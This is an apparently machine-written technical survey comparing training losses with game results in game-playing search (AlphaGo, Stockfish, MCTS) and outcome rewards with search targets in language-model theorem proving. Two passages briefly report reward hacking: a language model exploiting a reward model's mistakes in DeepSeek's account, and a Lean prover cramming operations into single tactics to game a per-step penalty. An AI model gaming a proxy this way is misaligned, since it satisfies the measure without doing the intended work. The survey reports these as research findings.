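The abstract credits the 66.5% to the tuned agent as a whole, but the detailed results attribute it to the formula for thinking time. The opponent was always another AlphaGo, so the figures don't measure how much the program improved against other players.

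The best settings depended on one another, and Chen and colleagues report that they could not have found them by changing one setting at a time, or in some cases two. The best settings also depended on search time. Fast players that searched for about 0.25 seconds needed very different values from the match version. These fast players generated the networks' training games, so tuning them by match results also improved the data used to compute the losses. Over successive versions, tuning gave more weight to the value network, which influenced the team's eventual decision to drop random playouts.

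### Stockfish trains on a loss and selects by games

The chess program Stockfish applies the same division of labour to more parameters. It uses minimax search instead of MCTS, but it also evaluates positions with a neural network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network trains on millions of positions evaluated by moderately deep searches. The first version gained more than 80 Elo over the handwritten evaluation.

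Training produces many versions of a network, and a script in Stockfish's training tools ranks them by strength by playing matches between them. A candidate then usually has to pass the same two tests as most other changes to the program before it replaces the current network. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets the short test at 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the long test at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Volunteers' computers play the test games through a system called Fishtest.

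The developers have good reason not to rely on the loss. In *Pytorch NNUE training*, Linscott describes a 2020 attempt to write a new training program. Its networks were still about 80 Elo weaker than Stockfish's best one, even though their loss was lower. Linscott concluded that the loss was correlated with Elo but did not represent it well. Part of the discrepancy may come from scale, because a network can order positions well and still have a high loss if its evaluations are on the wrong scale. The new program converted evaluations into winning chances with a factor of 600, while the older program had used about 361.

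Better targets did not guarantee stronger play either. Linscott's team expected evaluations from deeper searches to help, but a network trained from scratch on a billion positions searched to depth 20 was far weaker than one trained on positions searched to depth 5. Linscott attributed this to the network being unable to learn what such deep searches had found.

A more accurate network can also be slower to run, and the training loss does not measure speed. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (Next Chess Move, 2026), from a site that archives Stockfish's changes, describes a network trained with a different optimiser. When both versions could search the same number of positions, the new network was about 3.6 Elo stronger. But it was slower to run, and at the short time limit it was about 0.6 Elo weaker over 376,800 games. It gained about 1.7 Elo in very long games, and the developers accepted it.

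Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240217-1611* (2024) describes a network whose training loss penalised predictions 15% more if they were too high, so the loss did not measure accuracy alone. Such a penalty makes sense for a search that tends to select overestimates.

Stockfish also tunes some weights directly on results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* names the method as SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a close relative of evolution strategies. In each iteration, SPSA shifts every chosen parameter by an amount c in a random direction, and Fishtest plays two games between this version and its mirror image. Each parameter then moves towards the better version by

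c · r · (wins − losses)

where r is a small step size. Both c and r shrink during the run. The project's guide warns that tuning many values at once tends to produce random changes, and that values the program rarely uses are hard to move at all.

In 2021, the developers used 800,000 five-second games to tune 264 numbers in the network (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210628-1931*, 2021). A later change replaced 489 weights with values from about 31,000 games (Next Chess Move, *Update default main net to nn-1c0000000000.nnue*). Confirming that the second change was an improvement took another 422,242 games, and their results correspond to a gain of about 1 Elo.

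### How many games a small gain takes

A difference of 1 Elo changes the expected score by about 1/695 of a point per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of e Elo at the usual 5% significance level, a match needs about

N = (2.8 · s · 695 / e)²

games, where s is the standard deviation of one game's score. Without draws, s is 0.5. In the short test of the 489 weights it was effectively about 0.26, because nearly half the games were draws and the programs play each opening twice, once from each side.

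| True gain | Expected score | Games needed without draws | Games needed at Stockfish's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Elo | 54.3% | 1,100 | 280 |
| 10 Elo | 51.4% | 9,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 Elo | 50.4% | 105,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 Elo | 50.1% | 950,000 | 250,000 |

The number of games needed grows with the square of the precision, so measuring a gain one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many games. Fifty games per trial were therefore enough to guide the tuning of AlphaGo, where gains were around 100 Elo, but would be far too few to judge a single change to Stockfish. Developers with few computers often can't play enough games to tell which of two losses works better. For example, Tijink's *NNUE loss function, why MSE?* compared squared error with KL divergence and found a difference between −10 and +21 Elo.

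Fishtest plays fewer games by stopping each test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The short test compares two hypotheses, no gain and a gain of 2 on a version of Elo that adjusts for draws, and stops when one makes the results about 19 times as likely as the other. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends that weaker programs use wider ranges, such as 0 to 10 Elo, which need fewer games.

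A worthless change still has about a 5% chance of passing the short test. If developers submitted 1,000 such changes, about 50 would pass the short test, and fewer than three of those would also pass the long test. But the long test is slow. If each side makes 60 moves, the 235,074 long games for the 489 weights could take up to 12,500 hours on one processor core, or about 17 months.

### Search programs written by language models

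Tuning can only change numbers that a designer has put into the program. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, instead have a language model rewrite the search's code. The model proposes new rules for choosing branches, backing up values, dividing simulations among root moves and picking the final move. The system compiles each proposal, tests it in games, and uses the better ones as starting points for further changes.

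A search can look strong merely because it uses a good evaluation function. To separate the two, Li and colleagues run each new search and ordinary PUCT with the same evaluation function, against the same opponents, and compute

(F_new − F_PUCT) / (F_max − F_PUCT)

where F is the average score and F_max the highest possible score. If PUCT scores 0.2, the new search 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the new search has gained a quarter of what was available. This puts games with different scales on the same footing, and Li and colleagues average the result over 50 training games. A second measure compares the search with play from the move probabilities alone.

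One of the discovered programs multiplies its exploration constant by 1 + 0.05 ln|A|, where |A| is the number of moves. In Go, with 362 moves, this raises the constant by 29%. The program also lowers the starting value of untried moves further as the search goes on, especially for moves with a low prior. No single change helped everywhere, so the rules probably depend on one another, as AlphaGo's settings did.

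Li and colleagues then ran the discovered programs and 15 established kinds of MCTS with 50 milliseconds per move. The table shows how often the discovered search ranked above PUCT, averaged over five independent runs.

| Test games | Number of games | Ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65.2% |
| Existing games not used in training | 19 | 62.2% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70.4% |
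| Games with neural networks | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage carried over to new games but almost disappeared with neural networks, where the standard error was 8 percentage points. AlphaZero's search formula therefore seems hard to beat in the setting it was designed for. The networks were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and then kept fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a discovered search would provide better training targets. Specialised programs still won nearly every game at medium and high difficulty. Li and colleagues conclude that a better search cannot make up for missing knowledge in the evaluation.

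### Learning how long to search

An agent that acts in real time must also decide when to stop searching. The planning loss doesn't train this decision, because it has no term that penalizes search time. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) train a small network, called a gate, to choose the simulation budget at each decision. The gate learns from the game's rewards by reinforcement learning, while the AlphaZero-style planner stays fixed.

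In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate sets each search to last one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. The game continues during the search, and the standalone policy supplies the moves. A four-frame search is deeper than a one-frame search, but its move comes three frames later. In timed versions of Hex and Go, the board stays the same during a search, but the player's clock runs down.

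| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected score | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, expected score | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every agent runs the same number of simulations per frame on average, so the gain comes from using them at better times. The gate reacts quickly when a ghost is close in Pac-Man and searches longer when the Tetris board is crowded. In Speed Hex, the gate beat the best handwritten rule for using the clock, which scored 0.46. The results depend substantially on which version of the planner the gate uses, and Muppidi and colleagues have not yet trained the two together.

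### Parameters, information and opponents

| Route | What it adjusts | Feedback | What it may overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the search | all weights of the network | a target or reward at every move | the teacher's choices or the value estimates |
| Tuning on match results | 3 to 10 settings in AlphaGo, up to several hundred weights in Stockfish | one result per game | the opponent and the time limit |
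| Selecting code or learning budgets | program code or a small gate | average scores for code, rewards during play for the gate | the training games, opponents and planner |

Gradient training can handle by far the most parameters. MCTSnet's embedding network alone has more than 600,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes Guez and colleagues describe. The 250,000 training levels supplied roughly 16 million positions, each labeled with a correct move that took about 2,000 simulations to find. That is a lot of computation, but each label applies to a particular decision and can be reused in training. A game result is a single outcome for all the decisions in the game, so training on match results is worth the computation mainly when a few parameters have large effects, or when no target exists, as with thinking time.

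Match results also depend on the match conditions. In May 2026, Stockfish's developers accepted settings tuned for very long games. The new settings won more of those games but scored 1.5 ± 1.5 Elo lower at the short time limit, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026). Ratings depend on the pool of opponents as well (Stockfish FAQ).

Li and colleagues try to prevent overfitting by replacing the opponent whenever their programs have learned to beat it, but this did not fully protect the programs in games with hidden information. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, the amount a perfect opponent could gain against the program rose from 0.91 to 1.21 when they added an evolved component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards. The component had developed through play against the training opponents, and a perfect opponent can exploit its guesses by playing deceptively.

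## Why a policy that plays better alone can guide search worse

A policy that wins more games by itself can make a search agent weaker. The search uses the policy for a different purpose than playing alone, so the stronger policy may be a worse guide.

A policy can do two jobs in MCTS. As the prior, it determines which moves the search tries first, so it has to give every promising move enough probability to get a visit. The search can then correct the ranking of those moves. As the playout policy, it plays both sides from a new position to the end of the game, and the search averages the results of many playouts to evaluate the position. A playout policy can make many mistakes as long as they don't favour one side.

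Training a policy to win alone serves neither job well. The policy's expected score in a position is Σ_a π(a) q(a), where π(a) is the probability of move a and q(a) is its value. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the best move. If the network can't tell two kinds of position apart, it scores best alone by always playing the move that is better on average across them.

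### A sharp prior that hides the best move

Suppose move A wins 60% of the time in every position. Move B wins 90% of the time in two-fifths of positions and 20% in the others, for an average of 48%. The network can't tell these positions apart, but the search learns a move's exact win rate in the current position as soon as it tries the move. The search uses PUCT with c = 1 and sets Q = 0 for untried moves, and the agent plays the most visited move.

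| Prior for A and B | Win rate without search | Win rate with 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp: 0.99 and 0.01 | 59.9% | 60% |
| Broad: 0.70 and 0.30 | 56.4% | 72% |

The sharp policy plays better alone because B is worse on average. But it gives B such a small bonus that the search doesn't try B until about the 3,800th simulation, and B needs about 7,600 simulations to become the most visited move. With the broad prior, the search tries B on the ninth simulation. The agent then plays B in positions where B wins 90% of the time and A everywhere else.

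A designer can flatten a sharp prior by raising its probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them. A power of 0.18 turns 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.70 and 0.30, which solves the problem when there are only two moves. In Go, with up to 362 moves, flattening helps only if the policy still ranks good alternatives above bad ones. Training for the standalone score does little to produce that ranking, because the policy hardly ever plays any of the alternatives.

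The harm from a sharp prior also depends on the search rule, so a broader prior is not always better. Anthony and colleagues built a Hex program whose search adds an exploration bonus that doesn't depend on the network, so it tries every move at the root at least once. They tuned the temperature of the network's probabilities for the strongest search and settled on 0.1, which by the usual definition makes the probabilities much sharper.

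### AlphaGo's two policies

The best-known example is from the first version of AlphaGo. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained two policy networks with the same structure. The supervised network learned to predict human moves in about 28 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted 57% of moves correctly in new positions. The reinforcement-learned network began as a copy of the supervised network and played 10,000 batches of 128 games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, the REINFORCE algorithm adjusted its parameters according to the results.

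The reinforcement-learned network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Yet AlphaGo played better with the supervised network as its prior. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning aims for the single best one. The two networks probably also differed in which good moves they gave too little probability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more varied prior.

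AlphaGo's value network worked better when it was based on the stronger, reinforcement-learned policy than on the supervised one. The developers had that stronger policy play against itself, took 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained the value network to predict the winners. A value network should approximate the result of perfect play, and a stronger player's results are usually closer to that. It also outputs only one number per position, so it doesn't need to represent several good moves.

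AlphaGo also had a playout policy that was much weaker than either network and predicted only 24% of expert moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds. A version of AlphaGo that weighted playouts and the value network equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. The playouts added something that the more accurate value network lacked, even though the policy behind them played poorly.

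### Playouts need balance more than strength

Go programmers had seen the same effect in playouts nine years earlier. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) replaced the handwritten playout policy of MoGo, then the strongest 9×9 Go program, with one learned from self-play. With little or no added randomness, the learned policy won over 90% of its games against the handwritten one. But when an early form of MCTS played GnuGo using 5,000 simulations per move, it won 48.6% of games with the handwritten playouts, 9.4% with the learned ones and 8.9% with random moves.

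The same learned values were still useful as starting estimates for new moves in the tree. When Gelly and Silver used them this way, the win rate of an improved MoGo against a harder setting of GnuGo rose from 60% to 69%. Later simulations can correct a wrong starting estimate, but if the playouts themselves favour one side, running more of them does not correct the error.

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, turned this idea into a loss. Let V*(s) be the result of perfect play from position s, z the result of a playout, and δ the change in V* that one move in the playout causes. A policy is strong if E[δ²] is small. It is balanced if its errors cancel by the end of the game, so that the following imbalance is small:

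B = E_s[(E[z | s] − V*(s))²]

They illustrate the difference with an artificial game of 100 moves whose true value is 0. In one pair of players, one side's errors average 0.1 per move and the other's average 0.2, while in a weaker pair both sides' errors average 0.5. Each side makes 50 moves, so the stronger pair's results are off by 5 on average, while the weaker pair's errors cancel. Single playouts of the weaker pair vary more, with a standard deviation of about 5 instead of 1.6. Averaging 100 playouts reduces the weaker pair's standard deviation to 0.5, but averaging doesn't remove the stronger pair's bias.

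To reduce the imbalance, the training method changes the policy's parameters by

Δθ = α · (V*(s) − average playout result) · g(s)

where α is the step size and g(s) is the direction that raises the average result from s. Reinforcement learning always pushes each player towards winning more. Balancing does so only when the playouts rate a position too low, and it pushes the other way when they rate it too high. Since the true V* is unknown, Silver and Tesauro estimated it with searches of 10,000 simulations. They used separate playouts for the average result and for g(s), because chance errors shared by both would bias their product.

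They trained policies with 107 weights on very small Go boards and rated each policy in Elo, alone and in a simple search. The search ran 100 playouts after every legal move and chose the move that won most often.

| Training of the playout policy | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 1,031 | 0 | 970 |
| Imitation of expert moves | 671 | 1,107 | 569 | 1,047 |
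| Reinforcement learning, early version | 816 | 1,234 | 531 | 1,104 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1,159 | 850 | 1,023 |
| Balancing | 719 | 1,367 | 658 | 1,301 |

The early version is the policy from when its playouts gave the most accurate evaluations, after 20,000 training games on the 5×5 board and 10,000 on the 6×6 board. On the 5×5 board, further reinforcement learning made the policy 131 Elo stronger alone but made the search 75 Elo weaker. On the 6×6 board, the policy gained 319 Elo and the search lost 81. Balancing produced the best search on both boards, although its policy was about 200 Elo weaker alone than the one from the full run of reinforcement learning.

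In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin tested the method in Erica, a competitive Go program with a full tree search. Erica's playouts used 2,051 small stone patterns and seven features related to the previous move. Erica evaluated the 5,000 training positions itself, so the method didn't need a stronger program to evaluate them. With an earlier playout policy, trained to imitate strong players on 1.4 million positions from their games, Erica won 69% of its 9×9 games against the program Fuego. Balancing raised the win rate to 78%. When the imitation method was trained on the same 5,000 positions as balancing, Erica won only 41%.

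The balanced policy gave high weight to some shapes that a good player would avoid. Huang and colleagues suggest that these moves may lead playouts to the correct result about which groups of stones live or die. They therefore warn that the balanced weights may not suit the prior, which is meant to direct the search toward good moves.

Reducing a loss doesn't always improve the score, even when the loss is designed for the search. Erica's evaluation error on the training positions kept falling through 100 passes over the data, but its win rate peaked at 77.9% after 60 passes and was 73.5% after 100. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the decline could be chance, but the win rate clearly didn't improve further. The weights also didn't transfer to the full 19×19 board, where Erica won 33% of its games against GnuGo with them and 42% with the weights learned by imitation.

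### One move by the policy, the rest by search

A newer objective takes the search into account when training the policy. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, call it the tree-search policy gradient. The policy chooses one move, and MCTS chooses all the others. In the form from which they derive the gradient, the objective is

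J(π) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(s,a) Q(s,a)

where d(s) measures how often MCTS reaches position s in its own games, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent plays a and MCTS then finishes the game.

Soemers and colleagues wanted policies from which people could extract strategies for board games. Visit counts were a poor target for this because they include exploration. With an ordinary policy gradient, a simple policy learns to avoid the best line of play if that line leads to positions it can't handle. The new objective only requires the policy to choose a move after which the search does well.

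The gradient is

∇J ≈ Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(s,a)

The formula uses the search's value estimates instead of its visit counts, and it is exact only if d and Q don't depend on the policy's parameters. That assumption fails when the search uses the policy, because changing the parameters changes how the search plays. Soemers and colleagues leave out these effects because they consider them too hard to estimate accurately for a policy that runs the playouts. But the omitted terms are needed to tell whether the policy improves the search.

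The method also learns slowly about moves with low probability. If move A is worth 0.4 and move B 0.6, the gradient for B's logit is 0.05 when B has a probability of 50%, but only 0.002 when B has 1%. This can cause problems in the board game Yavalath, where a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. The policy learns early to avoid making three, which also lowers the probability of many winning moves, because a row of four contains a row of three. Soemers and colleagues therefore first train a policy on the usual cross-entropy with the visit counts, which doesn't have this problem, and use the new gradient to learn only an offset from that policy's parameters.

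They trained both kinds of policy on nine board games, with Hex on two board sizes, for ten settings in total. Each setting had five training runs of 200 self-play games each. Playing alone, the new policy was consistently stronger than the cross-entropy policy, in many games by a wide margin. They then used each policy for the playouts of an MCTS agent, which played against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. To make the comparison fair, the cross-entropy policy in this test also had an offset, itself trained on cross-entropy.

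| Game | Wins with cross-entropy playouts (95% interval) | Wins with tree-search policy gradient playouts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 28.0% (22.5–34.0) | 18.0% (15.5–20.5) |
| Knightthrough | 76.5% (73.5–80.0) | 63.0% (57.5–69.5) |
| Hex, 11×11 | 86.5% (78.5–94.5) | 71.0% (50.0–95.0) |
| Connect Four | 76.0% (72.0–80.5) | 72.0% (67.5–77.3) |
| Hex, 7×7 | 89.5% (84.0–95.0) | 88.5% (84.0–93.0) |
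| Othello | 69.0% (64.0–73.5) | 69.0% (66.0–72.0) |

In the other four games, both agents won more than 93% of the time, which left little room for a difference. The intervals are wide because they are based on five training runs with 40 test games each, and the two agents' intervals are clearly separate only in Gomoku and Knightthrough. Still, the policy that was stronger alone gave a lower win rate in eight settings, the same win rate in two, and a higher one in none. If the two policies were equally good in the search, the probability that all eight differences would point the same way would be 1 in 128.

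The new policy also put more of its probability on a few moves. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy policy is better balanced, in Silver and Tesauro's sense, but they didn't measure this. Both agents used the same cross-entropy policy as their prior, so the experiment didn't test the new policy as a prior. The policies were also linear functions of board patterns, and a deep network's errors might be less one-sided.

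### Expert Iteration against policy gradients in Hex

Training a policy on the results of its own games is not always the best way to make it win without search, either. Anthony and colleagues compared Expert Iteration with the REINFORCE method from AlphaGo on 9×9 Hex. Both started from the same network, already trained to imitate a search, and neither used a value network. REINFORCE then trained the network on game results, while Expert Iteration trained it on visit counts from 10,000-simulation searches.

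Expert Iteration produced stronger standalone policies than REINFORCE, and did so sooner, even though only REINFORCE trained directly for standalone wins. Expert Iteration also improved steadily, with little variation over five training runs. The comparison somewhat favors Expert Iteration because it measures training time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the computation used for random playouts in the search.

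A game result reflects play against one opponent. Anthony and colleagues argue that a search's plans are less likely to overfit to the current opponent because the search tries several replies to each move. Their result is compatible with what Soemers and colleagues found. The tree-search policy gradient also receives a search estimate for every move, while REINFORCE receives only the game's final result.

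Policy gradients can still be useful inside a search. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) uses REINFORCE during search to adapt a copy of the policy to the current game, and resets the copy before the next game. The search keeps the original policy as its prior at the root, so the adapted copy can't rule out a move there. In Hex, with 800 simulations per move, this search was on average about 65 Elo stronger than one with a fixed simulation policy and about 20 Elo weaker than MCTS. The differences grew when each search was used as the expert in Expert Iteration, and MCTS trained the strongest networks.

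### The score of a part and the score of the agent

The standalone policy's expected score, J_alone(θ), differs from the whole agent's expected score, J(θ). AlphaGo's reinforcement learning raised J_alone, whereas AlphaZeroES trains on J. Both methods use real game results, so both can be described as maximising the score directly, but they can change the same policy in opposite directions.

In the example with moves A and B, each percentage point of probability that training shifts from B to A adds 0.12 points to the standalone win rate. With 100 simulations, the agent's win rate stays at 72% until B's prior falls to about 10%, then drops to 60%. The standalone win rate keeps rising during this drop, so tracking it would not reveal the problem.

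Silver and Tesauro designed their loss partly to avoid the computation needed to measure J for every parameter setting. Each measurement also applies only to the number of simulations used. In the example, the sharp prior is better with no search, the broad one is better with 100 simulations, and both lead the agent to the right move with 10,000.

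## Outcome rewards and search targets in language-model reasoning

Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems face a choice like the one between the planning loss and the score. They can use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, or train the model on steps and values that a search produces. A process reward model is a second network that rates each intermediate step, so it can guide a language model much as a value network guides MCTS.

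The Chinese company DeepSeek tried outcome rewards, process rewards and MCTS while developing DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Only the outcome rewards worked well enough to keep. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof succeeded with an AlphaZero-style search at about the same time.

### Training on the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and learned only from rewards. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave a further reward for correct formatting. GRPO then gave solution i the weight

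A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and made solutions with a positive weight more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the question teaches the model nothing. Every word of a solution gets the same weight, so a detour in a correct solution earns as much credit as the decisive step.

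Training with this crude signal raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Its solutions also became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although no training target contained such behaviour. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, which also had supervised training and other rewards, reached 79.8%.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts with steps and search

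DeepSeek's researchers give three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computation. The researchers still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

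The MCTS experiment followed AlphaZero's loop. The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that the search could branch between steps. A pre-trained value model guided the search to answers. The researchers then trained both the language model and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and repeated the process.

A passage of text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so the researchers limited how far each node could be extended, and the search could then get stuck in poor solutions. The value model also had to guide every step, and they could not train one accurate enough to keep improving. Search with the pre-trained value model did produce better answers than the model alone, but the training loop, in which each improved model was supposed to support a better search, failed.

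The paper gives no figures for either experiment and says that the failures don't prove the methods unworkable. Outcome rewards also failed to produce meaningful progress on AIME problems in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of outcome training, while one trained only to imitate 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1 reached 72.6%. Copying a target can therefore work better than training on outcomes when a much stronger teacher already exists, but DeepSeek's search was not such a teacher.

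### AlphaProof's search and training targets

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's training algorithm. The company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

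*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a tree search for proofs in Lean. A state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a tactic, a command that transforms this state. The network proposes several tactics, Lean runs them, and those that fail never enter the tree. The search chooses among the rest with a formula similar to PUCT.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs, and the return then counts only the longest branch. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that take 3 and 7 further steps, the return is −8. The search works first on the part that looks hardest, because that part determines the value of the whole.

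AlphaProof's training problems are some 80 million Lean statements, which a language model translated from about a million problems. A faulty translation still gives a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The network trains on the tactics from successful proofs and disproofs, and its value output learns to predict the return. Lean checks the proofs that the search finds, so a bad value estimate can keep the search from finding a proof but can't put a false proof into the training data. In this respect, AlphaProof's targets are closer to an outcome reward than AlphaZero's visit counts are.

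The targets can still contain wasted steps. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a small open prover on the same plan and added a procedure that deletes steps and uses Lean to check whether the proof still holds. In one training run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. An exact checker makes this kind of repair easy, but there is no equally reliable test of whether a paragraph of ordinary reasoning was necessary.

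At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Extra training on variations of each problem during the contest helped AlphaProof, and some solutions took up to three days. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, which also uses MCTS, reached gold-medal performance in 2025.

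### Which differences matter

| | AlphaProof | DeepSeek's MCTS experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a step | Lean runs every tactic | no exact check |
| One move in the search | a Lean tactic | a passage of ordinary text |
| Recognising a repeated position | a program can compare proof states | two passages can express one idea in different words |
| Value to predict | steps left in a proof | promise of unfinished reasoning |

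AlphaProof's tactics are pieces of text, like the steps in language-model reasoning, so neither system has a fixed list of moves, and the number of possible moves does not by itself separate the two cases. But Lean removes the tactics that fail, and a program can discard those that only lead back to goals already seen. In one NanoProof run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path.

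AlphaProof also adds new candidates to positions that the search visits often. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, use the same idea in an open prover with 1.7 billion parameters. Their search asks the network for six more tactics whenever

M ≤ 0.05 · N^0.6

where N is the number of visits to the position and M the number of requests so far. A position gets about 3 requests in 512 visits and about 12 in 8,192. The number of candidates grows slowly enough for the search to examine them, but a poor first set doesn't trap it, as DeepSeek's fixed limit could.

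The quality of the value model seems to matter less than DeepSeek's account suggests, at least when a checker is available. Wang and colleagues tested their prover on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and it solved 195 of 244 with 32 attempts per problem and up to 8,192 simulations per attempt. When they replaced every value prediction with zero, it still solved 193, although its proofs were slightly longer. A smaller search might depend more on the values. They also trained the value output only on successful proofs, so it had little chance to learn to recognize dead ends. Still, given this result, exact checking is the best-supported explanation for why search worked in Lean but not in DeepSeek's experiment.

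The same study allows a rough comparison of search with outcome training at equal model size. Kimina-Prover-RL, which also has 1.7 billion parameters, writes whole proofs and solved 76.6% of the problems with 32 attempts, against 79.9% for Wang and colleagues' system. The gap is only eight problems, and an attempt is one written proof for Kimina-Prover-RL but a whole tree search for the other system. Several larger whole-proof models scored higher than both.

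The search's target was a proxy that training could exploit, as Goodhart's law predicts, even with perfect proof checking. Wang and colleagues' prover is penalized one unit per tactic, however much work the tactic does. During reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, partly because the model found more direct arguments. But the model also packed several operations into one tactic, and the median time Lean needed to run a tactic rose from 12.0 to 43.2 milliseconds. Every proof was valid, so checking did not prevent this. The researchers suggest including running time or tactic length in the penalty.

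General language models have since overtaken AlphaProof without its kind of search. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) let a model edit a Lean file, read the error messages and continue until the proof passes or the budget runs out. They tested it on 100 formal versions of research conjectures with known solutions, of which AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched that number for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. These models are much newer, and the experiment involved no training, so it can't show which training target is better. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete at equal computation. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent in which language models write proof outlines and can call AlphaProof as a tool to fill the gaps.

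### When the system samples many answers

A language model's score also depends on the system around it. If a program samples ten proofs and keeps any that Lean accepts, one correct proof is enough. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score is the average over all problems. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that since users often try a question several times, developers may want to train on pass@k directly instead of rewarding single answers.

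Suppose there are two problems. One policy always solves the first and never the second, while another solves each with probability 0.4.

| Policy | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one problem, never the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each problem with probability 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.994 |

Training on single answers favours the policy in the top row, but the other policy is better once the system samples at least two answers. A sharp prior can weaken a tree search for a similar reason. In Ba and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training on single answers with GRPO raised single-answer accuracy far more than it raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 32.

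The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so a small increase in p raises pass@k by that many times as much. For k = 10, this factor is 6.3 at p = 0.05 but only 0.02 at p = 0.5, where ten attempts already succeed 99.9% of the time. Training on pass@10 therefore puts nearly all the weight on problems that the model rarely solves.

A naive method would reward all k answers whenever one is correct, so wrong answers would benefit from appearing beside a right one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this hitchhiking and derives an update that rewards only the correct answers. If c of n sampled answers are correct, each correct one gets the weight

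k · C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 16 and k = 4, the weight is 4 if one answer is correct, 0.49 if eight are, and zero if at least fourteen are.

The method needs at least k answers per question, so training for pass@64 would take at least 64, four times the 16 that DeepSeek used. It also doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves in training. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct (p = 0.01), a group of 16 contains no correct answer 85% of the time.

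Some tasks give graded scores, and the system keeps the best of k answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first using reinforcement learning to optimize pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis with extending the approach to graded scores in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). The 2026 paper also proposes an update whose weights average to zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

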